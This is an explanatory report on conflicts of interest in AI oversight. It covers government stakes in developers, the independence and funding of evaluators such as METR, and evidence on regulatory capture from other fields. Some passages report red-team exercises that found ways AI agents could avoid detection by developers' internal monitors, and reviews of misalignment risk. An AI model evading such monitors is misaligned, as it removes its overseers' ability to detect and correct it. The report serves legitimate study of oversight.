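The government already receives a share of AI developers' profits through the 21% federal corporate tax, which can bring in up to 21 cents of each extra dollar of profit. A 5% stake would entitle it to about 4 cents of the remaining 79. If the government wanted lax rules for the sake of revenue, most of that motive would therefore come from the tax. But a stake in OpenAI alone would give it a reason to favor OpenAI over other profitable developers, which the tax does not.

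Altman's version, which would give the government 5% of every leading developer, would mostly remove that favouritism. It would also make the government a common owner of the whole industry. The government would gain nothing from the $10 billion moving from Anthropic to OpenAI, but it would lose $5 billion if a safety rule cut the developers' combined value by $100 billion.

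## How independent are the outside evaluators, auditors and funders?

AI developers choose most of the private organisations that check them, decide what those organisations may see and can remove some of what they write. Several evaluators also have ties to a rival of the company they assess, or depend on donors who invested in a rival. Even so, the evaluator with the deepest access to Anthropic published several findings in 2026 that Anthropic had reason to dislike.

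### How outside checking works in late 2026

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are at risk of losing control of their most advanced AI agents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get employee-like access to the company. A Ukrainian report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), describes the terms. Six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk staff. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

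OpenAI made a similar announcement in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It named four assessors:

- METR.
- Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive or scheme against their users.
- Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that builds tools for understanding how AI systems behave.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

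The White House accord of September 2026 includes broader commitments. Each signatory promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the auditor's reports, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). In December the six companies agreed deadlines with a government task force whose vice chairs include Scott Kupor, the former Andreessen Horowitz partner. They will hire an auditor by 31 December and aim to hold a board committee meeting by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

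| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's embedded assessors | Auditor under the accord | Board committee under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies equipment and free use of its models | METR takes no fee; OpenAI generally offers to pay assessors | Not specified, but presumably the developer | The developer |
| Who grants access | Anthropic | OpenAI | The developer | The developer |
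| Who can redact | Anthropic, within limits | OpenAI | Not specified | No public report promised |
| Who chooses the checker | Anthropic | OpenAI | The developer | The developer's board |

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. METR's team has similar access but lacks the examiners' authority. A bank can't choose or remove its examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could end the arrangement. Payment is less of a difference than it seems, since fees from banks fund the main regulator of America's national banks. Those fees are compulsory, so a bank gains nothing by threatening to withhold them.

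### METR's money and friendships

METR has never accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations made by their employees or at their direction. It can afford to refuse this money because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. Other assessors may take a fee. OpenAI offers to compensate its outside assessors, in cash or in free use of its models, and never makes payment depend on the result, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*.

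METR accepts free tokens, the units of text that developers charge for processing. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) objects that tokens are worth cash because they are the main thing developers sell. An evaluator has to run a developer's model to test it, so free tokens for testing are much like an accountant's access to the books. The objection is stronger for the tokens METR uses in its own research and engineering, which it would otherwise have to pay for.

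METR's funding ban covers developers and their staff but not their shareholders, so checking only whether METR takes money from developers would miss three links to Anthropic investors. Its published list of supporters includes Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, who was one of Anthropic's first investors, and people from Jane Street, a trading firm that has also invested in Anthropic. METR has also received grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder is Jaan Tallinn, another early Anthropic investor. None of these donors gives Anthropic a say in METR's work, and METR also has public funders, including Britain's AI Security Institute.

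Personal ties are harder to measure. Gyges quotes a METR report which disclosed that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also disclosed there that it worked from a shared research centre that hosted some of the developers' staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside, and that some of METR's staff might have to do the same under those rules.

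METR reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which Holden Karnofsky co-wrote. Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He used to run Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, which funded the research centre where METR began. METR had separated from that centre about two years before the review.

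Gyges goes further and suspects that $10 million METR received from a programme at RAND, a research institute, was really Coefficient Giving's money, passed on by arrangement. Coefficient Giving did fund the programme, but Gyges concedes there is no proof of such an arrangement.

A simpler criticism is that METR is much smaller than Anthropic. Anthropic has thousands of employees, while METR has told the press that it has about 35. Even a completely independent team of six could examine only a small part of Anthropic's work.

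### The same evaluator at rival developers

METR works inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and has also assessed Google and Meta. In a pilot in February and March 2026, all four gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Working with all four lets METR make comparisons that no single developer could. It also makes METR less dependent on any one of them, since it could still work with the other three if one withdrew.

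METR is a small nonprofit that holds secrets from four competitors. A leak could help one developer copy another, which is the same danger that a shared investor or director poses. METR has a published policy on protecting confidential information, but it reported two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

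Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, which now assesses Anthropic's closest competitor. Anthropic joined Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025. Menlo Ventures, a large investor in Anthropic, led the round. Press reports put Anthropic's contribution at $1 million, or 2% of the round. If Anthropic has kept the shares, it owns a small part of Goodfire.

The $1 million investment is a trivial amount for a company worth more than $1 trillion. Access to information matters more, since OpenAI would not want an assessor to pass what it learns to Anthropic. Confidentiality terms can forbid that, and the investment was already public when OpenAI chose Goodfire. It isn't clear which way the tie would bias a report, because Goodfire might be harsh on OpenAI to please Anthropic, its shareholder, or lenient to keep OpenAI happy as a client.

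### Zico Kolter, Dan Hendrycks and Scale AI

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay the release of a model. He is a director of the OpenAI Foundation and attends the board meetings of OpenAI's main business as an observer. He also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests how easily people can trick AI models into misbehaving. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published results from its tests.

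Kolter's two roles would conflict most clearly if OpenAI hired Gray Swan as its auditor under the accord, because his committee would then receive reports from a company he helped start. He could recuse himself from that contract, but recusal would help less with the wider problem that he learns OpenAI's plans while Gray Swan sells tests to OpenAI's rivals. No public evidence suggests that he has passed on anything confidential. His experience with Gray Swan probably also helps qualify him to chair the committee.

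Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and campaigns on AI risk. He became an adviser to xAI in 2023 and to Scale AI, a company that prepares training data and tests models, in November 2024. Each pays him a salary of $1, and he has no shares in xAI. In January 2025 the center and Scale released Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions that developers use to compare their models. xAI cited Grok 4's score on the test when it launched the model that July. Hendrycks was therefore advising a developer whose models were scored on a test he had helped design, though he had no financial interest in which developer scored highest.

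Hendrycks did have a financial interest in an earlier case. In 2024 the center's lobbying arm sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing and audits of the largest models. He owned shares in Gray Swan, and critics argued that the bill would bring companies like it more business. After others had drawn attention to the conflict, he removed it that July by giving up the shares, and he challenged investors who opposed the bill to sell theirs too.

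In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Scale publishes rankings of competing developers' models, so it could now rank Meta's models against its competitors' while Meta owns nearly half of it. Four months before the deal, the US AI Safety Institute had chosen Scale as the first outside company approved to test models on the institute's behalf.

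Soon after Meta took its non-voting stake in Scale, OpenAI and Google, two of Scale's important customers for training data, moved to reduce or end their work with it. They were worried about their secrets, which data work exposes much more than a public ranking does. Their reaction shows that a non-voting stake can be enough to make rivals stop trusting a supplier, but it doesn't show that any of Scale's test results were biased.

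### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a test of advanced mathematics with problems that no model had been trained on. OpenAI had paid for the test, but its contract prevented Epoch from disclosing this until 20 December. Epoch disclosed it that day, when OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25%. No earlier model had passed 2%. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying.

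Epoch apologised for the secrecy and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. It also kept some problems hidden from OpenAI. In April 2025 it tested the public version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%. The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated, because the released model was different, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and Epoch had updated the test. But Epoch did publish a result that embarrassed the benchmark's funder.

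Epoch AI's *Funders* now lists its clients as well as its donors. It has worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and for an investment arm of Sequoia, which owns part of both OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2026 OpenAI commissioned an audit of the FrontierMath data. Epoch considers whether it will have full editorial independence before it accepts a partner. It also invests some of its reserves in AI and semiconductor shares, so it gains financially when the industry it analyses does well.

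Of the funders and clients on that page, Epoch depends most on Coefficient Giving, a donor that has given it $47.8 million since 2022. That is about 96% of the donations for which the page gives an amount. Nearly half of the money arrived in October 2026. No developer on the client list is likely to matter as much to Epoch's survival.

### Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn

Most of Coefficient Giving's money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was among the first investors in Anthropic in 2021. The grant-maker also promised OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of that grant and stayed until 2021. The grant-maker disclosed at the time that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei, who later worked at OpenAI before helping to found Anthropic.

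Moskovitz and Tuna moved an Anthropic stake worth about $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. They can no longer profit personally from those shares, but the charitable work they support can still benefit. If the $500 million was based on Anthropic's March 2025 valuation of $61.5 billion, and the stake grew as fast as that valuation, it would be worth almost $13 billion in December 2026. The true figure would be lower because Anthropic has issued many new shares since then. The stake could still fund a great deal of safety research, and a fall in Anthropic's share price would leave less money for grants.

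Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. He also invested in DeepMind before Google bought it. He publishes lists of his donations, which include $600,000 to Epoch. His remaining stake in Anthropic, if any, is less clear, because a prospectus has to name outside shareholders only if they own more than 5%.

Some of Tallinn's public views conflict with his financial interest in Anthropic. He signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, which would have held back Anthropic too. He told Semafor that year that he was glad to see a company focused on safety but also regarded Anthropic as "proliferation".

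Funders can shape a field without asking anyone to change a conclusion. If a few donors pay for most safety research, researchers will tend to study the problems those donors consider important. Moskovitz and Tallinn both worry about catastrophic risks from future AI, as do many of Anthropic's founders. Researchers who care more about jobs, copyright or the power of large companies may find it harder to get funding from either man. The outlook the two donors share with many of Anthropic's founders would remain even if both sold all their shares.

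Anthropic's stock market debut will probably make the field more dependent on the company's wealth. Many employees now own shares that they can sell and donate, and the co-founders have pledged to donate most of theirs. METR would have to refuse donations from current Anthropic employees, but Fortune reported in January 2026 that AVERI, a new institute that promotes AI auditing, had accepted donations from non-executive employees of frontier developers.

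### Unwelcome findings about Anthropic and OpenAI

METR criticised Anthropic at least four times in 2026:

- In March, a METR researcher who had spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents reported several new weaknesses.
- In May, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion.
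- In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".
- In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low. But it considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

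Under the older terms that applied to the October review, Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it did neither. METR made small changes to the wording and method after hearing from Anthropic, but kept all of its conclusions.

METR had much more access for its November work but could publish much less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published with the review, explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

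Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable concern, especially if a faster race is dangerous. But removing the information also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered. They have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see, so METR's independence matters more as its access improves.

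Five days after the review appeared, Anthropic stated in an amended stock market filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, so it didn't simply accept METR's argument. The timing suggests that outside scrutiny may have influenced the statement, but Anthropic also had to make its disclosures accurate before it sold shares to the public.

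In a similar exercise in October, a METR employee and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. They found several ways an agent could avoid detection. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model is trained by trial and error. It now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

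These reports are good evidence that METR's ties to the industry haven't stopped it from publishing criticism. They can't show whether an evaluator with weaker ties would have been harsher, or which questions METR never asked. METR may also be more willing to publish criticism than an evaluator that needs the developer's fee.

### Definitions of an independent auditor

METR used to avoid the title of auditor. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an earlier statement, it said that its work on GPT-4 and Claude had been informal pilots and that it hadn't meant to claim it was providing meaningful oversight. The accord now requires someone to do that job, and proposals from 2025 and 2026 differ on who would qualify:

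- The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, expects an independent evaluator to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer.
- AEF-1, a voluntary standard to which METR staff contributed, covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).
- *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026), from AVERI, proposes levels of assurance. They range from a short audit of particular systems to continuous checks that would work even if a developer tried to deceive the auditor.
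- Anthropic's October 2026 criteria say that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and shouldn't depend on it.
- The White House accord asks for an "independent" auditor but doesn't define the word.

Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, calls this last omission a critical gap. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) warns that two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria and submit to outside quality checks. The gap is real, although Schellman sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from such rules.

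Anthropic's test is clear, but it covers only evaluators that own part of a developer. It would allow Meta's 49% stake in Scale and Anthropic's investment in Goodfire, where the developer owns part of the evaluator. The European test would probably stop Scale from assessing Meta, because Meta is its largest shareholder. It might not stop Scale from assessing OpenAI, even though Meta would benefit from a bad result for OpenAI.

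Whether the evaluators Anthropic has chosen are independent depends on how "dependence" is defined. One of them, Accenture, announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 under which it would train about 30,000 staff to use Claude and would sell services based on it. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic for its survival, so it may well count as independent, but it would be assessing the safety of a product that it also helps to sell. Anthropic is also in early discussions with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models whose investors include Google, Amazon and Nvidia, all of which also own part of Anthropic.

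## Do financial ties change what overseers decide?

Financial ties have swayed overseers in several fields outside AI, including drug approval, credit rating and pollution control. The effect depends on the kind of tie, and some studies find no effect. In AI, researchers have catalogued ties and lobbying, but no public study shows that a shareholding, a fee or a former job changed an overseer's decision.

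### Drug advisers with ties to competing companies

Before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides on a new drug, it often asks a committee of outside experts to vote on questions about the evidence. Some of these experts consult for drug companies or own shares in them. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) examined 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast between 1997 and 2011. The study separated members with ties only to the sponsor, the company whose product was under review, from those who also had ties to its competitors.

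| Member's ties | Odds of a pro-sponsor vote, relative to members with no ties | Chance of a pro-sponsor vote if a member with no ties has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 (not statistically significant) | 54% |
| Advisory board of the sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% |

*How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (Milbank Memorial Fund, 2014) found that committee members with financial ties only to the sponsor, the company whose product was under review, tended to vote in its favour. Those on the sponsor's advisory board favoured it strongly. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors voted much like members with no ties, though those who had accepted honoraria from both were less likely to support the sponsor.

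The evidence that ties on both sides cancel out is weaker than it looks. The published p-value implies a plausible range of roughly 0.77 to 1.75 for the odds of members with ties on both sides, so they may have been as biased as members with ties only to the sponsor. The study also can't show that money caused the votes, because a company may recruit advisers who already think well of its drugs.

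Other studies found little effect on committees' decisions. Public Citizen, a consumer group, analysed 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004 and found only a weak link between conflicts and votes. Pink Sheet, a trade publication, reported that excluding the conflicted members would not have changed the outcomes. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) describes a later paper with a similar conclusion.

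These results are compatible with Pham-Kanter's because conflicted members are usually a small minority. At the median meeting, about 13% of members had a conflict, or between one and two people on a committee of 12. Even if all of them had ties only to the sponsor, the bias in the first row of the table would add 0.15 of a vote. A conflicted official who decides alone has no unconflicted colleagues to dilute the bias.

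The result for members with ties on both sides matters most for AI, since some advisers work for rival developers. A drug vote often helps one company at its competitors' expense, so an expert with ties to both sides has conflicting interests. An adviser with shares in two AI developers is in the same position if the government is choosing between them for a contract. But a decision that affects the whole industry, such as a costly safety rule, could lower the value of both holdings. The adviser's interests then reinforce each other, as would those of a government that owned part of every developer. Pham-Kanter's finding therefore offers little reassurance when someone with ties across the industry helps write rules for all of it.

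Some ties pass through an intermediary. The FDA's committees include patient and consumer representatives, who may belong to advocacy groups that drug companies fund. The FDA has paid less attention to these ties than to the scientific members' ties, according to *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026). An AI evaluator that refuses developers' money but accepts grants from their shareholders has a similar tie.

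### Credit ratings for companies with the same owner

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. One of the largest, Moody's, became a separate listed company in October 2000. Over the next decade, two investment firms, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together owned about 23.5% of Moody's and also owned shares in companies whose bonds it rated. *Large shareholders and credit ratings* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2017) tested whether those companies received better ratings than they deserved.

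The working paper *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (2015) compares ratings from Moody's and its closest competitor, Standard & Poor's (S&P), on the same 9,550 new bonds issued from 2001 to 2010. Both agencies should have noticed if a company was in good financial health, so that alone should not explain a gap between their ratings. Moody's rated bonds from the most important investments of two Moody's shareholders 0.467 notches higher than S&P did. A notch is one step on the rating scale. An extra notch saved the issuer of an average bond about $400,000 a year in interest, so the typical advantage was worth a little under $190,000 a year.

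Moody's also took longer to downgrade these bonds, acting 71 days later than S&P when both agencies downgraded one by the same amount. The timing of upgrades did not differ significantly. Moody's favoured Berkshire Hathaway's investments more than those of Davis, which owned less of Moody's.

Kedia and colleagues found no support for two innocent explanations of Moody's higher ratings for companies with which it shared an owner. One was that Berkshire Hathaway was good at choosing healthy companies, but Moody's had not favoured the same companies before its stock market listing. The other was that Moody's knew more than S&P about the companies, but the researchers found no sign that its higher ratings went with a lower risk of default.

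*Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?* (2014), by the same researchers, found that Moody's became more generous to issuers in general after it went public. Part of the change in ratings for the shareholders' companies after the listing could reflect that wider shift. But general leniency doesn't explain the estimate of 0.467 notches, which compares those companies with others rated in the same years.

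Nobody has shown that either shareholder asked for better ratings. Their large holdings were public, so analysts could have known, without being told, whom a low rating would hurt.

The closest parallel in AI is an evaluator that shares an investor with a developer, as Goodfire does with Anthropic. The Moody's study suggests that such an evaluator could be lenient towards that developer even if the investor never intervenes. It doesn't show whether the evaluator would also be harsh towards the developer's rivals, which is the other worry. The two shareholders owned nearly a quarter of Moody's, and an investor with a smaller stake might have less effect. A nonprofit evaluator has no shareholders, so any bias would have to come through its donors or its access to models.

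### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides stronger evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers deliberately changed the auditors' incentives. Since 1996, the state had required its more heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the regulator. The rules barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their licence for false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and often paid less than the required measurements would cost.

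Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial at 473 plants. Half kept the old system. At the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
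- An independent agency repeated some of the measurements without warning. Auditors knew that the chance of such a check was 20%.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below it, presumably because passing by a wide margin might have attracted attention. The new system cut the share of false reports to about 6%. Auditors who worked under both systems during the trial reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' own honesty.

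The new audits also led plants to pollute less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The largest reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. Few studies of an overseer's independence also measure its effect on how the overseen companies behave.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Other data from the second year suggest that paying for accuracy helped, and random assignment alone might have achieved much less.

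Developers promised under the White House accord to hire auditors, but each developer chooses its own, which is closer to Gujarat's old system. An AI audit is also harder to repeat than a chimney measurement. A second evaluator could repeat a test of whether users can trick a model into giving dangerous instructions, but no instrument can confirm a judgement that the risk of catastrophe is low, so a lenient auditor would be harder to catch.

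### Patent examiners and securities lawyers

Overseers who hope for a job in the industry might go easy on it, or they might work harder to impress future employers. There is evidence for both.

US patent examiners often leave the government to join law firms that file patent applications. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Tabakovic and Wollmann linked more than one million applications to the examiners who decided them. The patent office assigns applications roughly at random among examiners in the same technical field, so examiners generally can't pick the best cases from a firm they favour.

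Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points in the grant rate. The gap remained when each examiner's decisions on different firms were compared, so it wasn't only because generous examiners were more likely to leave.

An examiner might also have favoured a firm because its applications were good, then joined it for the same reason. Three other findings make that less likely:

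- Examiners were lenient towards other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, where they might also have hoped to work. Grant rates there were 6.2% to 11% higher.
- The effect was weaker in years when firms hired few examiners.
- Patents that examiners granted to their future employers later received 21% to 27% fewer citations, a sign that the inventions were less important.

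Tabakovic and Wollmann don't claim that anyone made a deal, since an unspoken understanding would produce the same pattern.

Lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) behaved differently. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% later joined private law firms. The researchers judged how tough each lawyer had been by the damages collected, whether criminal proceedings followed and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

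The toughest SEC lawyers tended to leave for firms that often defended clients against the agency. Compared with lawyers who joined a firm with a median amount of this work, those who joined one at the 75th percentile had won 28% more in damages. Their cases were also 6.8% more likely to lead to criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to name the chief executive. These firms may have wanted lawyers who had proved their skill in difficult cases.

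There were some signs of favours too. On some measures, lawyers who later joined such firms had been more lenient if they worked in Washington or if the firm employed many former SEC staff. The study leaves out the easiest favour to hide, never bringing a case, because the SEC doesn't name those it investigates but doesn't charge. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) describes the research on SEC staff as inconclusive.

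The two studies may have reached different findings because the jobs differ. A patent examiner can please a law firm by granting a patent, and supervisors rarely examine the decision closely. An SEC lawyer faces a law firm as an opponent in a public case, where a weak performance would not impress anyone. Research on other jobs is also mixed. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite studies of bank examiners that found no sign of capture, and one that found rating analysts were slightly more generous to companies they later joined.

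Staff at an AI safety institute could face either incentive. A researcher who finds a serious flaw in a model shows a skill that developers want to hire. An official who decides whether a model is ready for release is more like the patent examiner, particularly if the reasons for the decision stay secret. Because only a few companies develop frontier models, a specialist who offends one loses a larger share of possible jobs than a lawyer who offends one law firm.

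Former jobs in industry seem less troubling in the SEC data. In a smaller sample of 195 records, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and those who had not. This gives some support to safety institutes that recruit from developers. But the lawyers' former firms represented many companies, whereas a former OpenAI engineer may have to test OpenAI's models and may still own shares in the company.

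### When disclosure makes advice worse

Many conflict-of-interest rules rely on disclosure, in the hope that people will treat a conflicted adviser's opinion with caution. The FDA's committee members had reported the financial interests that Pham-Kanter studied, and the holdings of Moody's shareholders were public, but bias appeared in both cases. The bias might have been worse if the ties had been secret, so these studies can't show how much disclosure helped.

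Laboratory experiments can test whether financial incentives change the advice people give. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked volunteers to guess the value of a jar of coins they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each volunteer received advice from someone who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the volunteer's guess was accurate, while others earned more if it was high.

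When volunteers learned that their advisers profited from high guesses, the advisers suggested even higher guesses. The volunteers discounted this advice, but not by enough, and they earned less than volunteers who didn't know about the conflict. The advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected. They may also have felt freer to mislead people who knew about the conflict.

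In a later set of experiments, *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013), people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it. They felt this pressure partly because refusing would look like an accusation, and it was weaker if they could decide in private.

Disclosure worked better when advisers could decline the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers were more likely to do so if they would have to disclose the conflict. In a commentary that the Milbank Memorial Fund describes, medical historian David Rothman similarly suggested that a new American database of drug companies' payments to doctors might make doctors less willing to take the money.

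Volunteers who guess the value of coins have much less help than a government department, which can hire its own experts or ask for a second opinion. Members of the public who read a redacted safety report are more like the volunteers. They may know that the evaluator has ties to the developer, but they can't see the missing evidence or work out how far to discount the conclusion.

### Studies of capture in AI policy

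*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives good reasons to expect regulatory capture in AI: innovation is rapid, resources are concentrated in a few companies, and those companies know much more than their regulators. Two 2026 studies have looked for evidence of capture in the record.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 ways companies can capture regulation, including lobbying, political donations, jobs for former officials and officials' shareholdings. The researchers read 100 news articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025 and counted 249 instances that fitted their list. The events were the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The most common kinds involved making public arguments, such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and avoiding existing laws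 or relying on disputed readings of them.

The study is useful for showing how companies try to gain influence, but it can't measure how often they succeed. Journalists write about conflicts more than about routine decisions, so the articles aren't a representative sample. A company that argues against a rule may also fail to stop it, or its argument may be right. Birhane and colleagues describe capture as an emergency, but a count of news reports can't support a conclusion that strong.

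In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined the evidence in 2,664 public comments submitted to American agencies on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. For a given length of comment, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organisations cited more research and law. These findings don't fit one theory of capture, which holds that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can match.

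That result covers only companies' public written comments. A developer that wants to influence an official can ask for a meeting instead. The study also didn't test whether agencies followed the comments. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules from many fields, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

Neither study compares the decisions of overseers who have financial ties with the decisions of those without. News investigations have mostly established that ties exist. For example, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in September that a United Nations panel on AI had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed. The UN acknowledged conflicts of interest.

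Ties to AI developers have most clearly affected what evaluators could publish. OpenAI held Epoch AI to secrecy terms, and Anthropic made redactions to METR's November 2026 assessment. There is no evidence that either evaluator changed a score or judgement to please the developer.

The method of the Moody's study could test for that kind of bias, because several organisations often score the same AI model. Scale AI's rankings would be a good place to start. If Scale's scores for Meta's models rose relative to other evaluators' scores for the same models after Meta bought its stake, that would be a warning sign, especially if Scale's scores for other developers' models didn't rise too. But Kedia and colleagues compared thousands of bonds, and Meta releases only a few major models a year, so the test could miss a modest bias. Officials would be even harder to study, because usually no second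 official without the tie decides the same case.

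## Which rules could limit the conflicts, and at what cost?

Most proposals close one channel and leave the others open. Some people also want the opposite, ties designed to make developers race less.

### A public register of stakes

A register would list every sizeable stake in a frontier developer, along with any board seat, veto, information right or supply contract that came with it. Britain has had a more limited register since 2016, which requires companies to name anyone who owns more than 25% of their shares or votes. A register for AI would need a much lower threshold, because a 25% threshold would exclude Google's 13.3% stake in Anthropic.

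Disclosure would help most with OpenAI, because outsiders have to estimate its ownership from its investors' accounts. The paperwork would cost little, but publishing contract terms could reveal prices to competitors, so regulators might keep the prices confidential.

A register doesn't close any channel by itself, and it might strengthen one. A manager could learn from it that the company's largest investor also owns its main competitor, just as analysts at Moody's could see which companies Moody's shareholders owned.

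### Limits on owning several rivals

The law professor Eric Posner and the economists Fiona Scott Morton and Glen Weyl proposed the best-known cap on shared ownership in *A Proposal to Limit the Anti-Competitive Power of Institutional Investors* (2017). In an industry with few competitors, an institutional investor could own as much as it liked of one company, or shares in several totaling no more than 1% of the industry. Index funds could exceed the limit if they stayed entirely passive. Posner and colleagues argued that investors would lose little diversification, because they could still own one company in every industry.

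The cap would let many venture funds keep their stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. If each developer made up 30% of the industry, a fund with 1% of each would own 0.6% of the industry, which is within the limit. Amazon is not an institutional investor, so it would need a separate rule.

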